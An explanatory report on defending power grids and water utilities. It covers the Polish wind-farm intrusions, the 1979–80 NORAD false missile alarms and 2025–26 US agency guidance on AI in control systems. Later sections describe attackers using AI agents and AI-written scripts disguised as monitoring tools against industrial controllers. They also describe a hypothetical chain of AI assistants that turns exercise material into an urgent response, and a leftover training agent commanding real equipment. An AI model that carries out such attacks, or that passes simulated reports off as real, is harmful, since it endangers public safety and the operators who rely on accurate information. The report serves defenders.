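Enercon's turbines ran under local control. A turbine can measure the wind and the voltage at its own terminals, but it cannot detect an overloaded power line 50 kilometres away. If the Polish grid operators had needed less power from the 30 sites that day, they could not have ordered it remotely. Designers can limit this risk by combining the choices. For example, a wind farm could hold its setting for five minutes and then continue under local control with a cap on its output.

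If every wind farm shuts down as a safe default when its control link fails, an attacker who can break the links can shut down the wind farms without sending a command to any turbine. For this reason, it is usually better for power plants to keep running under local control when the link fails.

Heartbeats are also limited because they show that something at the other end is transmitting, but not who controls it. An intruder who has taken over the server can keep the heartbeats going, and the equipment will then never switch to its lost-link behaviour.

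### How much a second link helps

A link that works 99 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. If a site has two such links and they fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so the site has a working link 99.99 per cent of the time and is cut off for about 53 minutes a year.

Some failures hit both links at once, for example when both radios share a power supply. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If *u* is the share of time that each link is down, and *b* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then the site is cut off for roughly

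*bu* + ((1 − *b*)*u*)²

of the time. With *u* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081. Availability falls to about 99.89 per cent, and the site is cut off for about nine and a half hours a year. A tenth of the failures has made the total downtime about eleven times longer.

A third link of the same kind would hardly help. If the common causes disable all three, the site is still cut off for about 8.8 hours a year. With just two links, halving the share of common-cause failures would cut this to about 5.2 hours. An operator with a limited budget should therefore first look for what the existing links have in common.

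The Polish substations show how easy it is to overlook a shared part. Their main and backup links both ended at the same RTU, so neither was of any use when it failed. At the heat plant, the attackers got in through a mobile link of the kind that many sites keep as a backup. Every extra link gives attackers another possible way in, and the availability formula doesn't account for that risk.

*b* also depends on who or what causes the failure. If one password opens both links, *b* is effectively 1 against anyone who has it, and the second link adds no protection against them.

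### Shared suppliers, firmware and passwords

Thirty power plants are close to a single target if they use the same equipment with the same login, even if each has a different owner. Dragos points out that standard configurations make an attack easy to repeat, and that small renewable sites often have tight budgets and are too small for stricter rules to apply.

The Polish attack suggests that buying from several manufacturers gives little protection on its own. The sites had RTUs from two makers with quite different software, but the attackers disabled both kinds because both still had their default passwords. Using several suppliers also costs more, since crews need more training and more types of spare part, and somebody has to follow security notices for every product. Operators should first give each device a unique password, which would cost far less and would have prevented most of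 the damage that CERT Polska describes.

Using different suppliers matters more for communications. When a shared satellite service failed in 2022, grid operators kept control of the grid because they reached the turbines by another route. The operator has to check that two routes are separate, since two companies may rent capacity on the same cable or satellite.

CERT Polska applies the same reasoning to private mobile networks. It advises owners to stop connected devices from contacting each other, and to trust such a network no more than the internet if they cannot check how it is set up.

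### Repairing damaged controllers

The smaller heat plant recovered quickly because staff were on site and had copies of the control logic. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, asks every operator of vital systems to be able to rebuild them rapidly and to run them for three months while isolated from all other networks. Three months seems reasonable, given that the last Enercon turbines had been cut off for nearly eight weeks by 19 April 2022.

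A rebuild needs clean copies of firmware and settings. The copies have to be offline, because an intruder who can wipe a controller may also be able to wipe a backup on the same network. Under the Australian guidance, operators should also test the copies, according to the security company OPSWAT. A backup from last year may lack this year's changes to the plant, and a drill lets the crew find that out before an emergency. The law firm Crowell warns in its summary of CISA's 2026 advice that recovery procedures sometimes depend on a licensing server or an office network that is also down.

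Software cannot repair every damaged controller. The attackers entered the heat plant through one controller and corrupted its storage, and a factory reset did not revive it. The quickest remedy is to swap in a spare, which also lets the crew keep the damaged unit for investigators. When the plant's staff reset the main controllers, they erased the logs that might have shown what the attackers did.

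Crews should also disconnect outside links before they restore any equipment. Staff at the plant began restoring equipment at about 7:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have stopped the same controllers again. Crews should change the passwords before they reconnect, because a new controller with the old default password is as exposed as the one it replaces.

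Labour often limits how fast operators can restore many sites that fail together. Enercon reconnected about 26 wind farms a day up to 22 March 2022 and about 19 a day over the following four weeks. Its crews worked around the clock, and it had secured a large stock of modems early. An operator can estimate its recovery time from the number of sites, the number of crews and the hours each visit takes.

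Until the repairs are done, people have to run the equipment by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* urges operators to practise this regularly. Manual operation is easier at a staffed heat plant than at an unmanned substation, which crews must first drive to, perhaps through the snowstorms that Poland had that week. Crews in the field also need a way to talk to the control room. TechInformed reports that CISA now tells operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and vendors may all be unreliable in a crisis. Mobile phones are a poor emergency channel if the failed control link used the same masts. A separate radio system is better, provided that staff test it and keep its batteries charged.

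### If many sites had tripped together

Polish officials gave different accounts of how close the country came to a blackout. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, said in January that it had been "very close", according to Notes from Poland (2026). Two days later the prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the attack had at no point threatened the transmission network, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). CERT Polska's analysis supports Tusk. It found that the attackers' access created a risk of disruption to generation at the sites, but that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the grid.

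The available figures support that conclusion. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. When generators drop out, the grid's frequency falls, and other plants have to raise their output within seconds. Grid operators in continental Europe keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity in Poland at around 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5 per cent of the country's output. Even if all the affected plants had been running at full power, losing them would have used less than half of that reserve.

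A larger attack could exceed the reserve. If the 1.2 gigawatts all belonged to the 30 sites, each had about 40 megawatts, and 75 such sites at full output would supply 3 gigawatts. If weaker wind reduced output to a third of capacity, it would take about 225 sites. Once a loss exceeds the reserve, automatic relays disconnect whole districts to reduce demand. If that is too slow, more generators disconnect to protect themselves and the shortage grows. The whole grid may then shut down, and operators would have to restart it.

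An attacker would need more than access to do this. According to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*, Dragos could not tell whether the intruders in Poland had tried to send operating commands, and noted that taking control requires detailed knowledge of how each system is set up. Identical sites make this easier, because an attacker who has learned one has largely learned the others.

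How quickly a grid loses power matters as much as how much it loses. Suppose Enercon's turbines had been running at a third of their capacity in February 2022, and each had stopped when its modem failed. Europe would have lost about 3.7 gigawatts, which is more than the fast reserve. Because the modems failed over roughly 45 minutes, the loss would have averaged about 80 megawatts a minute. Other plants could probably have kept up with that, but losing the same amount in one second would have been far more dangerous.

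Designers can make a mass trip less harmful by preventing sites from acting at the same time. If a site has to stop when it loses its link, it can wait a random number of minutes first, and its local controls can limit how fast output falls unless a real fault requires a faster cut. Sites also need a random delay before returning to full power, because hundreds of wind farms returning in the same second would upset the balance between supply and demand.

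## False missile warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, sent out several false warnings of Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack reached live warning displays. In June 1980, a failed chip put false missile counts into messages to other command posts. Nobody had attacked the system in either case. Military aircraft took off both times, but officers soon realised the warnings were false because the satellites and radars that sent them data directly had detected no missiles.

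### Satellites, radars and one computer centre

The warning satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine shortly after launch, and radars picked up the missile some minutes later. Because the two methods relied on different physics, the same thing was unlikely to cause a false detection in both. NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined the reports and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the alarms, write that the satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent data directly to those posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD.

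Duty officers routinely discussed ambiguous signals in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. A further step would have brought in the president, but it had never been taken. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America.

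### The simulated attack of November 1979

NORAD was testing software on the same computer system that handled live warnings. Shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a simulated attack appeared on the live display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines.

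Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at SAC noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared.

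Meanwhile ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but his version is more likely to be right because the memo was secret and Carter could easily have checked it. Carter wrote on the memo that this was "a serious mistake" and that Brown should have reported it immediately, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

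Press reports blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), was less sure. After four months of tests, investigators could not reproduce the failure or tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of money.

### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip in the device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, the fault returned and lasted longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's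 *False Missile Alert* (1980), in which Brown reported to Carter four days later.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
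| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC telephoned NORAD early on, but NORAD's staff saw no missiles on their own screens, which received the data by a different route. They could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Officers at every post soon disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, each post was seeing different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack.

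The effort to end the alarm caused part of the reaction. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, such a conference also put command aircraft on alert. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no attack. The president's command aircraft taxied into position before the Pentagon told its crew to wait, according to a fact sheet circulated by Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980).

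To find the fault, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June. Engineers had added software to catch the error, but when the fault came back on 6 June, it did not stop the false messages, and a test reached live displays, as in November. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD judged the warning false at once, SAC stood down after 17 minutes, and NORAD switched to a backup computer.

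In an often repeated story, an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, dated the call to November 1979 in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile counts fit the June date better.

### How an error-detecting code works

SAC needed a way to check that the missile count it received matched the one NORAD's main computer had produced. After the alarms, NORAD added two kinds of error-detecting code to its messages.

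A parity check adds one bit to each small group of bits, chosen so that the number of 1s is even. In common character codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit. If a fault flips that bit, the number of 1s becomes odd and the receiver rejects the group. If two bits flip in the same group, the number of 1s stays even and the check misses the error.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a checksum for the whole message. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and attaches the remainder. Suppose the message is 31000, where the last three digits are the missile count, and the divisor is 97. Since 31000 = 319 × 97 + 57, the sender attaches 57. If a faulty chip changes the count to 200, the receiver divides 31200 by 97, gets a remainder of 63 instead of 57 and discards the message.

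Real CRCs use a form of binary division. A 16-bit remainder has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so a randomly corrupted message has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the check. A well-chosen code also catches every error that flips only one bit. But a fault that keeps corrupting messages will eventually produce one that passes. If NORAD sent one message a second and a fault scrambled all of them, a false one would pass about every 18 hours on average. The receiver should therefore also raise an alarm when several messages in a row fail the check.

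The code can detect only changes made after it is calculated. NORAD's faulty chip was in the device that assembled the messages after the main computer had analysed the data. If that device had calculated the code after the chip changed the zeros, the code would have matched the false count and SAC would have accepted the message. The code would have caught the 1980 fault only if it had come from the main computer.

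An error-detecting code would not have prevented the 1979 alarm, because the simulated attack data was well-formed and the code would have matched it. Authentication, the remedy for forged railway commands, would not have helped either, because the messages came from NORAD's own computers. Both methods can show that a message arrived unchanged, but checking whether the attack it reports is real requires sensor data.

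### Separating tests from live work

The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced the failures to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's main remedy for the 1979 failure was a $16 million test site in Colorado Springs, away from Cheyenne Mountain, with computers that worked like the live ones. Approval took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

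NORAD also changed its line checks to ordinary test messages with no missile counts. New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. A new display let staff see what they were sending, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.

In November 1979, Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer ruled out a repeat. But test data went out as real again on 6 March 1980, when an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test of the satellite system. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), no forces reacted because the participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights at NORAD marked the test, and all the command posts shared an open voice line. Test organisers therefore need precautions that still work when the separation between test and live systems fails.

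### Rules for any agency's exercise

An agency that rehearses an attack on a power grid or a railway faces the same risks, so it should run the exercise on a network with no connection to live equipment. Some tests, such as checking whether a real control link works, need live equipment. For these, the agency can copy the precautions NORAD took in March 1980.

Every exercise message should have a label that makes live systems reject the message. The error-detecting code should cover the label, so that a message that loses it by accident fails the check. The check does not protect summaries of the message, because the person or AI model writing one may leave the label out.

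In October 2026, as armed forces began to use AI to write exercise material, Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* warned that a simulated attack could be mistaken for a real one. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The commander sees three reports that agree, but all come from the same invented event. The article mentions a US Army planning experiment with AI tools and NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, an exercise with about 8,000 participants. The announcements of the experiment and the exercise did not report any simulated information being mistaken for real.

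The scenario is still plausible because a summary can omit the label that marks a report as part of an exercise. Live systems should therefore treat any report without a known origin as unverified until somebody traces it to a sensor or witness outside the exercise.

Accounts and keys issued for an exercise should expire when it ends and should authorise only the actions it needs. Otherwise, a training agent left running by mistake could send commands to real equipment a week later. Eurasia Review also recommends a separate decision before anything moves from rehearsal into operational use.

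Everyone involved in an exercise needs an agreed way to stop it. On 3 June 1980, the duty officer tried to end the alarm with a procedure that also launched an aircraft. A code word that only halts the exercise would avoid this, if staff can send it over a voice line independent of the exercise network. Organisers need another phrase for real emergencies, because players may mistake a real alarm for part of the script.

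Organisers can test these rules before relying on them. They could remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected system, and record what gets through.

### Human judgement and luck

Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. Starting the bombers' engines helps protect them from being destroyed on the ground, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. The events partly support this view, since officers doubted the warnings within minutes each time. But they could do so because they had direct data from the sensors. An officer at SAC with only NORAD's display would have had much less reason to doubt it.

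According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, Stanford professor Scott Sagan argues that the alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if political tension had been higher. A test was unlikely to coincide with an alarm on an ordinary day. Brown put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year, and if 60 were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one falling within a particular half hour would be about 1 in 300.

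A crisis would change that calculation, because a real launch would be more likely and officers would be more nervous. U.S.-Soviet relations were poor in June 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, but the two countries were not in an immediate confrontation. The numbers produced by the faulty chip were also easy to disbelieve. The 1979 simulation was more convincing, so the quick response to it is better evidence that the human checks worked.

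SAC's response was more worrying, because its crews were instructed to react to any sign of attack and acted before anybody had checked the data. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". SAC changed the rule after June 1980. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or data directly from the sensors indicated an attack.

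Waiting for confirmation is risky because missiles from submarines can arrive within minutes. Acting on every alarm is risky too, and Brown feared that officers might come to ignore a real one. False warnings had not stopped by 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

Agencies can reduce this conflict by requiring stronger evidence for more harmful actions. A grid operator could send crews to substations on a single warning, since it can easily call them back. Before cutting power to a city, it should look for confirmation from a source whose data does not pass through the same computer. Operators also need to decide in advance what to do if that second source fails and sends no data.

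## Government guidance on AI and network defence in industrial control, 2025–2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, CISA and partner agencies issued three documents on AI and network defence for organisations that run control systems. Over the same period, hackers attacked more than 100 American water systems and disrupted controllers in the energy sector.

| Document | Subject | What operators should do |
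|---|---|---|
| *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, December 2025 | AI that operators install in their own plants | Ask whether the plant needs AI at all, test it away from live equipment, keep people in charge of important actions and be able to run without it |
| *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, April 2026 | Intruders who are already inside the network | List all equipment, divide the network, restrict every account and prepare to isolate and rebuild systems |
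| Alert on agentic offensive frameworks, 30 November 2026 | Attackers who use AI agents | Expose less equipment to the internet, detect intrusions sooner, rehearse the response and name the people who may cut connections |

CISA and its eight partners state that the principles are voluntary. The zero trust guide is mainly for federal agencies, though any operator can use it.

Agentic offensive frameworks are programs that use language models to automate stages of an attack. According to MeriTalk, CISA had responded to many incidents involving them at government bodies and infrastructure operators, but did not give a number. CISA also said the frameworks use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as human attackers, only faster and against more organisations. If so, operators can counter most of the AI threat with defences engineers already understand, provided those defences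 work quickly enough.

### The attacks on water and power controllers

Analysts saw a sharp rise in Iranian-backed hacking after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026). In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven agencies attribute a series of attacks since at least March to an Iranian-affiliated group. The victims included local governments, water systems and energy organisations. The agencies do not name the victims or report a blackout.

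The attackers looked for badly configured controllers exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software. They changed or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

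On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the effects in four towns. Braham's treatment plant went offline, and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible until the plant was running again. Plymouth lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, so its staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running, although the attack affected their automated controls.

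By 1 August, Michigan had reported attacks on nine systems, all operating safely, according to the Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Shea (2026) put the number of affected states at seven in *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*. In September the count reached more than 100 systems in 12 states, according to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figure cited in RedState's *IT Breach at New Colorado Water System* (2026). Two of these systems were in Colorado, where intruders changed pumping cycles and disabled alarms.

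Nobody has officially attributed the July attacks. Federal authorities were investigating whether Iran was responsible, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026), but in September the FBI declined to comment. The security firm Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard that compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in 2023. Tenable cites the group's past attacks on small utilities and the timing of the July attacks, which came four days after the agencies updated their warning about Iranian hackers. The suspicion is reasonable, but anyone who can find an exposed controller could have attacked the same towns.

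AI's role is clearer in a separate campaign against Siemens controllers than in the Minnesota attacks, which officials have not publicly linked to AI. In the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August, five agencies report that unnamed attackers were using AI to write attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies think the attackers were mostly exploring and testing to prepare for later disruption.

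### Zero trust and old controllers

On a traditional network, users prove their identity once, when they connect, and the computers inside then trust them. Under zero trust, the network checks each request against the user's identity and the circumstances, and its designers assume that an intruder is already inside.

Suppose an engineer wants to change the pressure setting of a pump. A zero trust system would check the engineer's password and a second proof of identity, confirm that the laptop belongs to the company, and look for a work order that covers this pump. It would then allow that one change for a limited time. An intruder on the same network, or an AI agent using a stolen password, would have to pass all these checks separately for each pump.

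CISA and its partners call the blanket use of office-style zero trust in operational technology (OT) "neither reasonable nor feasible", because many old controllers have no separate user accounts and no way to check who sent a command, and some processes cannot wait for a login check. A controller that adjusts a valve ten times a second would miss 20 adjustments if it had to wait two seconds for a login server. If the server failed, the valve would be stuck.

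The guidance recommends placing login checks in front of old equipment. Remote users first log in to a jump host, a well-protected computer that is their only way to reach a controller. The fast exchange between the sensor, the controller and the valve continues without a login. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the controller defenceless against anyone who gets past the jump host or plugs in a laptop behind it.

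### An imagined water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies 5 million litres of water a day to a town of 20,000 people. It has a treatment plant, two water towers and eight pumping stations, which communicate with the plant through cellular modems. An AI model forecasts demand and recommends pumping schedules and chlorine doses. One employee looks after all the computers, which is realistic. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, security executive John Watters describes an American utility with one IT person for everything from email to the treatment controllers.

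The employee starts by listing every controller, modem and program, and everyone who can connect to them. CISA advises doing this by listening to existing traffic rather than scanning the network, as office staff often do, because a scan can knock an old controller offline. Listening misses devices that rarely transmit, so somebody also has to visit the pumping stations and open the cabinets.

An inventory can reveal a forgotten modem before an attacker finds it, though it does not block attacks. The NSA and its partners warn that owners who leave remote access to contractors may not realise that their controllers are exposed. Compiling an inventory mainly takes staff time. Monitoring every part of the network with special sensors may be too expensive.

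Some evidence suggests that inspections find real problems. Since fiscal year 2025, the EPA has identified more than 900 vulnerabilities in over 650 water systems and helped remove about 700 of them, according to RedState, but nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

The next step is to take the controllers off the open internet by putting a firewall and a secure gateway in front of them. This blocks the method the FBI describes, because an attacker cannot reprogram a controller without a connection to it. The evidence for this step is better than for most of the advice, since investigators traced real attacks to exposed controllers. But it does not prove that controllers behind a gateway are safe, and in Poland the attackers came in through the gateways.

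Removing the connection costs money for equipment and upkeep, and it makes remote access less convenient. Small utilities often run their systems through consumer remote-access software or put controller screens directly online, according to Tenable's researchers in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). An operator who used to check a pump from home by phone would have to go through the jump host. Some new devices have AI features that need an internet connection, so the utility should ask before buying whether the device works without one.

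Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that small utilities can no longer rely on being overlooked, because of AI agents. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but an agent can search a small organisation's old software and forgotten web addresses with little effort. Roth recommends removing every feature and connection that nobody can justify. This is an expert's judgement, but the attacks on small towns in 2026 make it hard to dismiss.

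### Dividing the network

The utility now segments its network, with firewalls between the office computers, the control server and the pumping stations. CISA advises keeping office and control network accounts completely separate, so that a stolen office password does not give access to anything in the control network. Each zone should also be able to keep working without the others.

Operators can make the divisions finer by setting permissions for individual values in a controller, which CISA calls microsegmentation. A reporting program could then read the water level in a tower but not change the level at which the pump starts.

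Firewalls need regular attention, because staff add exceptions for urgent jobs and forget to remove them. CISA ranks segmentation among the most effective defences for OT. This ranking is mainly a judgement from experience, but the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant supports it, because it came through an unsegmented mobile network.

A one-way link is a stricter barrier. Its hardware, called a data diode, has only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. At the utility, it carries pump readings from the control network to the office, where the AI model runs. An intruder who controls every office computer still cannot send a command back through the link, because the control side has no receiver. This protection comes from the hardware, so it does not depend on anyone choosing the right settings.

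Because the link is one-way, the receiver cannot request lost data, so the transmitter has to repeat messages or add extra data for repairing losses. The pump manufacturer also cannot use the link for remote maintenance and must send a technician or use the jump host. A diode does not protect against an infected USB stick or a modem at a pumping station, so the utility needs the inventory first.

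CISA and its partners generally favour having the plant push data out to the AI model, with no permanent connection from the model into the control network. A cheaper version is a firewall that allows only connections that start inside the plant, but replies still travel back over those connections, and a flaw or wrong setting in the firewall could let an intruder in.

### Least privilege and separate logs

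Least privilege means that each person and program has only the access that its task requires. The utility could let the pump manufacturer connect to one pump through the jump host on Tuesday from nine to eleven. If a thief stole the manufacturer's password and tried it on Saturday, the jump host would block the login. The AI model has permission to read data but not to change settings. CISA similarly warns organisations not to grant AI agents in general broad access to critical systems.

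Strict permissions slow people down. If a technician has to wait an hour for approval while a pump is overheating, staff will soon find an unofficial way in, a risk CISA warns operators about. Many old controllers also have a single shared account, so the jump host has to record who is using it. The case for least privilege is based mostly on expert judgement, supported by incidents in which one password gave access to many systems.

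An intruder who takes over a control server may erase evidence of the intrusion. The utility therefore copies its logs to a separate system that nobody can reach from the control network, and nobody can alter the copies afterwards. Such copies would also have survived the factory resets at the Polish heat plant.

Separate logs help only if somebody notices what is in them. Unusual traffic is easier to spot in water systems because their networks change little. If a pumping station normally receives one message a minute from one server, 50 messages in quick succession or a command from another computer is suspicious. Software can learn the normal pattern, but the learning period has to include unusual conditions, or a burst water main will set off false alarms. Engineers can also list the valid commands for each situation and set an alarm for any others.

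CISA's red team tested monitoring at two infrastructure organisations that had asked for it. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that at one, the testers moved from computer to computer without the security centre raising an alarm. The other caught and isolated the first intrusion, then intercepted part of a second attack that the testers started from inside the network. Two tests cannot show how common either result is, but they show that organisations with security staff can differ greatly in what they notice. The imagined utility has no security team and would probably have to share one with its neighbours.

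As a cheaper alarm, the utility could set up a decoy, such as a fake controller that no employee has any reason to contact, so that any connection to it is a warning. Ireland's cybersecurity centre recommends deception because AI agents currently favour speed over stealth and are likely to touch such traps. Decoy files had already proved useful at the larger Polish plant in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cautions that decoys must change as the agents do.

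### AI advice in the control room

Operators already use AI for narrow tasks. According to CISA and its partners, they typically run predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot a failing pump, and use language models for business tasks on data that has left the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). These models can produce plausible but false information, and any AI model can become less accurate as conditions drift from its training data.

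At the utility, the AI model might recommend raising the chlorine dose from 2 to 3 milligrams per litre. An operator reads the model's reasons, tests a water sample by hand and enters the new dose only if the result supports it. The hand test matters because the 2026 attackers falsified screens, and an operator who checked the advice against those screens would be relying on false data. Human approval with an independent measurement can therefore stop bad advice, whether the model made a mistake or an attacker fed it false readings.

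False alarms can take up a great deal of an operator's attention. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pump readings a day and a real fault appears once in 100 days. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy readings, it raises ten false alarms a day, or about 1,000 for every real fault. The operator will soon approve or dismiss them without looking. To raise only one false alarm per real fault, the model must wrongly flag no more than one healthy reading in 100,000. The agencies advise operators to compare false alarms with the frequency of real faults in this way, and a utility can do so with its own records before it connects the model to anything.

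The agencies also recommend testing a model on separate equipment first, setting a threshold at which the plant returns to ordinary automation, and writing contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. These are sound engineering practices, but the agencies cite no trials showing that human approval prevents accidents in control rooms. Human approval may work poorly where the AI is nearly always right, because people stop checking it.

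### Physical limits and manual operation

An attacker who can rewrite a controller's program can remove any limit that exists only in that program, as happened to one of the victims the FBI reported. CISA recommends separating safety systems from control systems. The utility can go further and set some limits in hardware.

For example, a water utility that treats 5 million litres a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre uses 10 kilograms of chlorine a day. US rules allow an average of up to 4 milligrams per litre in drinking water. If the utility installs a dosing pump that can deliver at most 20 kilograms a day, no command can push the dose above 4 milligrams per litre while water flows at the normal rate. But at half that flow, the same pump could reach 8 milligrams per litre. The utility therefore also needs a separate chlorine sensor with a relay that cuts power to the pump when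 the level gets too high. The relay must be wired directly to the pump, with no network connection.

Such limits stop a harmful command whether it comes from a hacker, a faulty AI model or a tired employee. They also reduce flexibility, because a utility that needs an unusually high dose after contamination would have to change the equipment by hand. A small pump cannot deliver more than its physical capacity, but engineers still have to test for dangerous combinations they may have missed.

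Some controllers have a simpler physical protection, a mode switch on the device. For those made by Rockwell Automation, the FBI and its partners advise turning the switch to the "run" position. This blocks remote changes to the program, although an intruder at the operator's screen could still send ordinary commands. The switch costs nothing to use, but a technician has to travel to the site for each program update.

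If everything else fails, staff must run the pumps by hand. Suppose the two towers hold 2 million litres when full. The town uses about 208,000 litres an hour, so half-full towers last 4.8 hours without pumping. If a crew needs 45 minutes for each station, including the drive, two crews can put all eight stations under manual control in three hours. On a hot day when demand doubles, the water lasts 2.4 hours, so two crews are too slow. Three crews can finish in 2.25 hours.

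Plymouth's experience shows that manual operation can keep a service going during a real attack. This requires enough trained staff, and AI can make it harder to keep them trained, because people who rely on a model lose practice in judging pumps and doses themselves. A drill should therefore include a day without mobile phones, office systems or the AI model. Under its CI Fortify programme, CISA asks operators to plan for this kind of isolation (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

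### Who may disconnect the network

Fast attacks leave defenders little time to confer. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials eight minutes after the first infection on average, according to MeriTalk. Elastic sells defensive tools, so it has an interest in making attacks seem urgent. But Roth makes a similar point about defenders, who can receive an alert within seconds and then need an hour to decide to take a system offline.

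CISA recommends naming in advance the people who may contain an attack. A utility could allow the night operator to cut the office connection and all remote access without phoning anyone, since the plant can run without these links and staff can restore them later. The operator would still need the plant manager's approval to stop water treatment, unless the safety system was compromised. Software could safely make some of the smaller disconnections on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance, drawing partly on a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, found that approval chains and teams built to handle one incident at a time were among the hardest problems to fix.

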